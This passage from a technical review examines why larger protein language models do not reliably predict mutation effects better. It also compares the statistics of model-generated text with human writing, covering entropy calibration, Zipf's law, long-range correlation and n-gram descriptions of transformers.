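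About 20% of mutations to PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours, were harmful in two experiments, one on cell growth and one on stability. The 150-million-parameter ESM-2 model's scores had correlations of 0.55 and 0.46 with these measurements, while the smallest and largest models both had correlations below 0.3. The smallest model gave most mutations scores near zero. The largest gave nearly every original residue a probability close to 1, so it predicted that most mutations would be harmful.

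Across the 154 experiments, the models Hou and colleagues tested predicted best when their average loss on the original protein was about 1.2 (in natural logarithms), or a typical probability of 0.3 for each residue. ESM-2 models of every size did about equally well when the loss was near this value, but the largest models had losses below it on more proteins.

Overconfidence alone cannot explain the decline, because stretching all the scores doesn't change a rank correlation. The order of the scores must also get worse. Better evidence for this comes from Hou and colleagues, who compared each language model's probabilities with those of family models. The language model predicted fitness best on proteins where the two agreed most about which residues evolution had conserved. The family models were also more reliable when confident. Among the 10% of residues to which EVE, a neural network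 fitted to one family at a time, gave the highest probability, an average of 12.8 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful. Among the top 10% for the largest ESM-2 model, the average was 9.0.

Hou and colleagues use these comparisons to dispute Weinstein and colleagues' explanation of the decline. They argue that larger models cannot be failing only because they estimate the true distribution better, since the total likelihoods of proteins under ESM-2 barely correlate with those under family models. The objection is reasonable, but it takes the family models' likelihoods as the standard. If Weinstein and colleagues are right, family models predict fitness well partly because they fit the distribution imperfectly, so agreement with them is little evidence of which model is closer to the true distribution.

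More data has not brought steady improvement either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested 14 AMPLIFY models on 213 ProteinGym experiments. Each model had 120 million parameters and was trained on a different yearly snapshot of the UniRef100 database, from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation rose and fell from year to year, peaking at 0.38, about the same as the column model's on a slightly different set of experiments. The average fell consistently between 2018 and 2021, although the database gained about a billion sequences.

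Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, because they remain sensitive to which sequences are added. But there was only one model for each year, so chance differences between training runs could also produce such fluctuations. Hou and colleagues compared five models that differed only in their random seed and found that the losses for about 10% of proteins differed by more than 0.5. For one protein, the loss was 1.1 in one model and 2.3 in another.

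The results were clearer for beta-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme with many known relatives. The models' correlations with four experiments on it rose from about 0.25 with the oldest data to more than 0.6 with the newest. The four experiments measured nearly the same mutations. A simple regression trained on one of them predicted the later ones with a correlation of about 0.6, whichever AMPLIFY model supplied its inputs, but it was mostly predicting repeat measurements of mutants it had been trained on.

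### Where larger models help

Larger models do predict masked residues and protein structures better. They also tend to predict fitness better when researchers fine-tune them on measurements, as Hou and colleagues note. This is consistent with larger models containing useful information that the likelihood ratio does not capture.

Results on FLIP, a benchmark for predicting fitness from limited measurements, are mixed. *Exploring Large Protein Language Models in Constrained Evaluation Scenarios within the FLIP Benchmark* (Mollon, Gonzalez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) kept the ESM-2 models fixed and trained a small network to predict the measurements from the models' activations. The table shows rank correlations on test data, with those on training data in brackets. The first two tasks are to predict the melting temperatures of proteins. In the other two, the network is trained on variants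 of the small protein GB1 that have few mutations and tested on variants that have more.

| Task | 6 layers, 8 million parameters | 33 layers, 650 million | 48 layers, 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting temperature, human | 0.680 (0.715) | 0.700 (0.780) | 0.660 (0.955) |
| Melting temperature, human cell | 0.650 (0.690) | 0.670 (0.765) | 0.610 (0.960) |
| GB1, up to two mutations in training | 0.465 (0.460) | 0.590 (0.790) | 0.635 (0.880) |
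| GB1, up to three mutations in training | 0.820 (0.850) | 0.840 (0.905) | 0.850 (0.960) |

The deepest model overfitted badly on melting temperature but ranked the GB1 variants best, as measured by correlation. That advantage is less certain because its squared error was higher than the 33-layer model's in both GB1 tests shown. The overfitting may come from the small network rather than the language model. The deepest model gives that network 5,120 numbers for each residue, four times as many as the 33-layer model, and so more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

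Viral proteins are another exception. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark on which larger language models predict the effects of viral mutations better than smaller ones. They explain that viral proteins are rare in the training data, so even large models give them likelihoods below the range where predictions are most accurate, and further scaling raises the likelihoods towards that range.

In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar viral proteins are to the ESM models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. It is 1 for a model that is certain and right, and 20 for one that considers all the amino acids equally likely. The models' training database contains about 119 clusters of cellular proteins for every cluster of viral ones. In ESMC, a 600-million-parameter model, the median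 perplexity was 3.2 for cellular proteins and 15.3 for viral ones. Typical viral proteins are therefore far outside the best range that Hou and colleagues found, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 3.3, although the two groups calculated perplexity slightly differently.

The model's representations of proteins also vary mainly with perplexity. Bigot and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each protein and looked for the direction in which these averages varied most. This direction accounted for 73.1% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.961 with perplexity. Cellular proteins were at one end and random sequences at the other, with viral proteins in between.

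To check whether the gap came only from which sequences the model had seen, they tested 1,723 cellular proteins released after the model. These had a median perplexity of 5.3, much closer to that of the familiar cellular proteins than to that of the viral ones. This rules out memorisation of individual sequences as the main cause. But a new cellular protein usually has relatives in the training data, so the control does not show whether the gap comes from a shortage of viral examples or from real differences in how viruses evolve.

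Scaling improved predictions far more for some viral families than for others. As ESMC grew from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, the share of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5% to 17%. Most of the large gains were in families such as the retroviruses, which have some proteins with counterparts in cells. Proteins from the influenza family mostly stayed above the threshold. Larger models therefore seem to extend what they have learned about cellular proteins to similar viral ones.

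The model retained some information about viruses despite its high perplexity. A linear probe on the activations of the larger models could distinguish viral from cellular proteins almost perfectly, much better than perplexity alone could. The study did not test fitness predictions, so it does not show whether the models could use this information to make them.

### Copying from a repeated sequence

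A model can also give a sequence a very high likelihood for a reason unrelated to fitness. Kantroo and colleagues found that many of the protein segments with the lowest perplexity under ESM-2 consisted of repeated motifs. They then appended a second copy to each of 1,000 natural segments, and the perplexity of the doubled sequences was close to 1, the lowest possible value. The same happened with random strings of amino acids, which have no biological function, and even with the smallest ESM-2 model.

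The model was copying each masked residue from the other half of the sequence, much as forecasting models copy from their context. In one example, where the masked residue was tryptophan, it correctly gave higher probability to large, water-repelling amino acids. With a second copy of the sequence present, it gave nearly all the probability to tryptophan. Masking the matching position in the second copy as well restored the uncertainty, but masking a different position there did not.

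They then replaced the tryptophan in the second copy with lysine, whose electric charge makes it a poor fit. The model then predicted with certainty that the masked residue was lysine. The likelihood ratio would therefore score a mutation to lysine as a large improvement, even though the model's earlier prediction had rated it unsuitable. In thousands of other segments, the predictions also shifted towards the residue in the matching position.

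Copying lowers the loss in training because natural proteins contain repeats. A second copy still lowered perplexity even when half of its positions had been changed. A left-to-right model benefits less, because it has nothing to copy until the second half begins. For a random string followed by its copy, the model's perplexity is about 20 on the first half and can fall to 1 on the second. The average loss is then half of log 20, which gives an overall perplexity of √20, or about 4.5.

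The effect also depends on architecture. CARP, a convolutional model, became certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 residues. A model based on a variant of Mamba never became fully certain, even with 32 copies of a very short unit. Larger models can copy in more complex ways. In RNA, a stretch of sequence can pair with a reversed, complementary copy of itself. An RNA model with 650 million parameters used such copies to predict a random sequence with near certainty, while one with 33.5 million did so only partly.

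This suggests one way larger models could lower their loss without learning more about fitness. But Kantroo and colleagues did not compare the distorted scores with laboratory measurements, so their experiments do not show how much of the decline on ProteinGym comes from copying. The risk is greatest for natural proteins with repeated domains, where a model's score may reflect only whether a mutation makes one copy differ from the others.

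### Imperfect measurements and unequal inputs

A model's predictions can correlate poorly with an experiment and still be right about natural selection. Selection acts on whole organisms in nature, while an experiment may measure only how tightly a protein binds another molecule or how well it withstands heat. A mutation can make a protein more stable but less active. ESM-IF1, which predicts residues from the protein's structure, predicts stability much better than GEMME but organismal fitness much worse, so their overall ranking depends on how many experiments of each kind the benchmark contains and how it averages them. In a blog post, Carlin objects that researchers report a single average over ProteinGym's very different measurements.

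The comparison with family models is also unequal. GEMME receives an alignment of the protein's relatives, while ESM-2 receives one sequence and must rely on what its weights retain about the rest of the family. Language models that also take relatives as input tend to predict fitness better, even when smaller, according to arogozhnikov. VespaG, another method in that survey, trains a small network to convert ESM-2's activations into GEMME's scores, and outperforms other methods that need only a sequence. The activations therefore contain family information that the usual likelihood ratio does not fully use.

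Family models are weaker for proteins with few known relatives, because they have few sequences to learn from. In the AMPLIFY results, predictions for proteins with many relatives tended to improve as the training data grew, but the trend was weaker or even downward for proteins with few. This gives little sign that language models help most when relatives are scarce, as they might if they drew on other families.

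## The statistics of text that language models generate

Protein researchers can check a model against laboratory measurements, though these are imperfect. Nobody can write down the process by which people produce ordinary text, and no experiment measures it directly, so researchers compare the statistics of model-generated text with those of human writing. Generated text becomes less like human text as it gets longer, and this drift shrinks only slowly as models get larger.

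### A test that does not need the true entropy

The entropy rate of a source is its average uncertainty about the next word, given all the earlier ones. Nobody knows this number for human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, use a test that avoids the problem. If q(x) is the probability that a model gives to a text x of T words, the test compares two averages of the same quantity:

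loss on human text = average of −log q(x)/T over texts written by people

entropy rate of the model = average of −log q(x)/T over texts generated by the model

If the model matches the source, the two kinds of text have the same distribution, so the averages must be equal.

Comparing a model's entropy rate with its loss can reveal a mismatch between the model and the source, but it cannot rule one out. A model that ignores context and gives every word its overall frequency has an entropy rate equal to its loss, yet it generates incoherent text. The model that assigned probability one half to every digit of the parity source also passes the test, with an entropy rate and a loss of 1.00 bit per digit.

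Braverman and colleagues applied it to four models. The table gives perplexities, which are the exponentials of the two averages. The researchers took the second average from the 700th word of more than 500 generated texts. For GPT-2, they used several New York Times articles as the human text because its creators had not published the original data.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity of its own output |
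|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2's next-word predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 61 equally likely words on text it had generated, compared with 24 on human text, a difference of about 1.4 bits per word.

A very small excess loss can produce a large drift in generated text. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a model that follows the true source but has a 1/T chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. If T is 1,000, the excess loss is at most about 0.0014 bits per word, but on average about 37% of the words in a 1,000-word generated text are random.

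Their correction reweights whole texts:

q′(x) ∝ q(x)^(1+α)

They choose the α that minimises the loss on human text. At that minimum the two averages are equal, and the loss is no higher than before, because α = 0 gives back the original model. The exact correction requires a sum over all possible texts, so they devised a practical version that looks one word ahead and adjusts each candidate word according to how uncertain the model would be after it. This lowered the perplexity of the Penn Treebank model's output by almost 20 points, a little over half of the gap in the table.

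### Drift in larger models

These models are tiny by current standards. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the test on 19 pretrained models from four families: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens.

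The models' loss per token stayed level or fell slightly from the beginning to the end of human text, but their entropy rose steadily over the course of text they generated themselves. For articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

Cao and colleagues fitted the gap between entropy and loss as a power of model size. For articles and stories, the exponent was around −0.05, so making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by only about 11%. For code, it was around −0.3, so the same increase roughly halves the gap.

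They explain the difference by the number of rare items. Suppose that a model learns from m words, and the i-th most common word has a probability proportional to i^(−α). Some words will occur only once in the training data. If the model generates such a word, it has to continue from an unfamiliar context, and in this simplified picture it then derails for good. If this happens with a small probability s at each step, the share of derailed texts after t steps is about st, so the average entropy rises in a straight line. For a very large vocabulary,

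s ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

With α = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts s by about 54%. With α = 1.1, it cuts s by only 19%, because a larger sample keeps turning up new rare words. The same reasoning could apply to rare ideas.

| Text | Measured α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
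| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The theory correctly predicts that drift should shrink fastest for code. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to be strong evidence, and the formula does not strictly apply to the Wikipedia articles because it requires α to be above 1. The formula is also about the amount of data, while the fits use the number of parameters. Every Pythia model trained on the same data, so the theory does not explain why the larger ones would drift less. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families do better because their developers used cleaner and less varied text at the end of training, but most have not published the details.

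### Temperature and instruction tuning

Language models can nevertheless write long, coherent answers, because engineers alter the learned distribution before people use it. One method lowers the temperature τ, which means raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.8, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes about 5,600 times less likely. Other methods remove the least likely tokens, which makes the loss infinite on any human text that contains a removed token.

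Cao and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95. Lower temperatures reduced the entropy of the output but raised the loss on human text. The temperature at which entropy and loss matched was similar for large and small models, as one would expect if both drift at similar rates.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, generally had the same two effects and left some of the largest models with too little entropy. In the Llama 3 family, tuning seemed to widen the gap instead. Cao and colleagues suspect that the software split that family's text into tokens incorrectly.

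They describe these changes as improving quality but reducing diversity, which they measure by the loss on human text. That loss is a good measure of how well a model covers human writing but a poor measure of variety, since a model that generated random letters would have very varied output and a very high loss. The results show that tuned models cover human writing less well, but not how much their answers vary.

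The test also compares averages, so texts with too much entropy could cancel out texts with too little. Excerpts from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model include both kinds. The lowest-entropy excerpts were repetitive, like a long list of storm names, or copied from the training data, and the highest-entropy ones were nonsense.

Cao and colleagues prove that calibration need not raise the loss. Their method extends the one-word correction of 2019 to the whole remaining text. If H(w) is the expected total entropy of everything that would follow a candidate word w, the new probability is

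q′(w) ∝ exp[(1 + α) log q(w) − α H(w)]

This method penalises words that tend to lead to confusion later. The proof assumes that a separate program can learn to predict H(w) accurately. The method is impractical because it would need one such predictor for every token at every position.

### Word frequencies and long-range correlation

Linguists have found several other regularities that a model's output should share. The best known is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. Output that violates this law is clearly unlike human text, but meaningless text can obey it too.

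Suppose someone types at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely. There are 26ⁿ possible words of n letters, and each has probability 27^(−(n+1)). The frequency of the word with rank k therefore falls roughly as k^(−1.01), since log 27/log 26 is about 1.01. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using such random text as a baseline when interpreting the statistics of generated text.

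Hilberg's hypothesis is more demanding. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a claim about H(t), the total entropy of a passage of t words. Besides a part proportional to t, H(t) contains a part that grows more slowly:

H(t) ≈ ht + At^β, with β between 0 and 1

A passage of length t provides 2H(t) − H(2t) of information about the next passage of the same length. Under the hypothesis this equals A(2 − 2^β)t^β, so it keeps growing as the passages get longer. According to the paper, when entropy is estimated with a standard compression algorithm, the hypothesis holds more uniformly across texts than Zipf's law does.

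Other tests use the surprise of each token, its negative log-probability under some scoring model. The Hurst exponent measures how long unusually high or low surprise tends to persist. It is 0.5 for a series with no long-range dependence, and *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) reports a value of 0.70 ± 0.09 for human language. The Hölder exponent measures how similar the series looks at different scales, with lower values meaning more self-similarity.

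Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, compared these exponents in human articles and more than 240,000 articles generated by Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Gemini 1.0 Pro. At temperature 1, the larger pretrained models came closer to human text on both exponents. However, their output was still less self-similar than human text and had more long-range dependence, so a loss of earlier context doesn't fully explain the difference. Generated articles also varied widely compared with human articles, which fell within a narrow range.

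At temperature 1, text from the two larger pretrained models also matched human text in average surprise. This is compatible with the entropy drift because Alabdulmohsin and Steiner cut every article to 400 tokens and scored it with a fixed set of models, while Cao and colleagues followed each model's own uncertainty for up to 1,024 tokens. The longest gap in Alabdulmohsin and Steiner's analysis was 320 tokens, so "long-range" here means at most that distance.

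*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier comparison of five scaling properties of text found significant differences between human and generated text.

### N-gram rules and grammars

The simplest structured model of text is the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from how often each word followed the last n − 1 words in the training data. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how much of a transformer's behaviour such counts can reproduce. His rules can keep each recent token, drop it, or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words, another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog", and a third counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

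For each context, he picked the rule whose predictions came closest to the transformer's. The two agreed on the most likely next token in 79% of cases on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. The match was closest where transformers trained on differently shuffled data made similar predictions, even if the context was rare. Simple rules described the network well early in training, and longer rules gradually replaced them.

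These percentages overstate what an n-gram model could do alone, because each rule is chosen using the transformer's own prediction. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them. The result still shows that a few recent tokens are often enough to account for the top prediction, which fits the earlier evidence that long-range structure contributes little to the loss.

N-gram models fail to reproduce the long-range statistics of human language. Braverman and colleagues cite measurements by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, who found that the mutual information between two symbols in human language falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. In an n-gram model, correlations eventually fall faster, at an exponential rate (unless the model cycles with a fixed period). For example, in a chain with two equally common states that stays in the same state 90% of the time,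 the correlation between two positions d steps apart is 0.8^d, which is 0.11 at 10 steps and 0.00001 at 50.

An n-gram model also cannot satisfy Hilberg's hypothesis. A 5-gram model carries only the last four words from one passage to the next. With a vocabulary of 50,000, four words hold at most about 62 bits, however long the passages are. A hidden Markov model has a similar limit, set by its number of states. A transformer can carry much more, but only within its context window.

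The result for a grammar depends on what it generates. A probabilistic grammar that produces each sentence separately creates no correlation at all between words in different sentences. A grammar that builds the whole text as one tree can do much better. In a balanced tree with two branches at each node, words d positions apart are typically about 2 log₂ d steps apart along the branches. If each step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, the correlation at distance d is

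0.8^(2 log₂ d) ≈ d^(−0.64)

The correlation decays as a power law and is still about 0.08 at 50 words. Nested structure can therefore produce the slow decay seen in text, but a grammar with the right decay may still generate nonsense.

### Shortcuts, accumulated errors and deliberate changes

Generated text can differ from human text for three reasons, which researchers can distinguish using different comparisons. A shortcut causes wrong predictions even when a person wrote all the preceding text. Accumulated errors appear only when the model continues from its own output, and they grow with the length of the text. The effects of deliberate changes, such as a lower temperature or instruction tuning, appear when researchers compare the altered model with the original.

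By this standard, accumulated errors cause the entropy drift. The models were pretrained and sampled at temperature 1, their loss stayed level on human text, and the gap grew with position. This also counts against the 2019 finding by He and colleagues that the damage from a model's own text does not seem to grow, although they measured something different.

The first mistake still needs an explanation. It could come from a shortcut that fails in an unusual context, or equally from a rare word the model hasn't learned well, as Cao and colleagues assume. Their measurements don't distinguish between the two. A direct test for shortcuts would need passages in which the recent words favour one continuation and the distant context favours another.

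The cause of the excess long-range dependence is less clear. For instruction-tuned models, part of it is deliberate, because Alabdulmohsin and Steiner found that tuning raised the Hurst exponent at temperatures below 1. For pretrained models at temperature 1, they suggest accumulated errors as the cause and cite Bachmann and Nagarajan, although accumulated errors did not cause the path-star failure.

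Another proposal is that people write from an intention c, which a model has to infer from the opening of the text. If a prompt is an outside intervention, the model should average over intentions using p(c), but training teaches it to use p(c | opening). This mismatch could matter when a user invents a prompt, but it can't explain errors in continuing a real article, because its opening does carry information about the writer's intention.

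### Adding features of the whole sequence

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*, combine a neural model with a few explicit features of the complete sequence. If r(x) is the probability that an ordinary next-item network gives to a sequence x, the combined model is

P(x) ∝ r(x) × exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

Each φ is a feature chosen in advance, such as whether a certain pattern is absent, and each λ is a learned weight. The entropy correction of Braverman and colleagues has the same form, with the sequence's log-probability as its only feature.

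Training adjusts the weights until each feature is as common under the model as in the data. The combined model is hard to sample from directly, so Parshakova and colleagues drew 20,000 sequences from it by generating candidates with r and rejecting some. They then trained a new network of the original type on these sequences.

The experiments tested the method with LSTMs on random strings of 30 binary digits, all containing a fixed motif of 10 to 14 digits somewhere. An automaton with fewer than 500 states can generate such strings perfectly by tracking the position in the string and the progress through the motif. The features included the motif itself, an extended version, its first half and four irrelevant distractors.

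In one experiment with a 14-digit motif and 5,000 training strings, the results were as follows. Losses are in natural logarithms per character.

| Model | Loss | Strings containing the motif, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| New network | 0.47 | 95.9 |
| True source | 0.45 | 100 |

A model that captured the length of the strings but not the motif would have a loss of about 0.67. The original network had therefore achieved about half of the possible reduction in loss while almost never producing the motif. It had partly learned the motif, and its strings often contained pieces of it. In the combined model, the motif feature had a weight of −10.1, which heavily penalises strings without the motif, while the distractors had weights close to zero.

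The new network's advantage shrank as the training data grew. Averaged over several motifs and sets of features, the original network's loss was 24% higher than the new network's with 500 training strings and 18% higher with 5,000. With 20,000 strings, the advantage disappeared because the original network could learn the motif without help.

The result also depended on having the right feature. When Parshakova and colleagues left out the motif and supplied only its extended version or its first half, the new network still beat the original on small datasets but no longer came close to the entropy of the source. The motif feature almost specifies the answer, and they call it an extreme form of prior knowledge. Nobody has an equally complete feature for ordinary text, though a weaker one, such as the distribution of text lengths, might still help.

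Even a perfect feature would sometimes not produce a good next-item model. Parshakova and colleagues describe binary strings that must satisfy a cryptographic condition. A program can easily check a finished string, so the combined model can learn that the condition matters. But a network that writes one digit at a time could not learn to satisfy the condition in new strings, no matter how many examples it was trained on.
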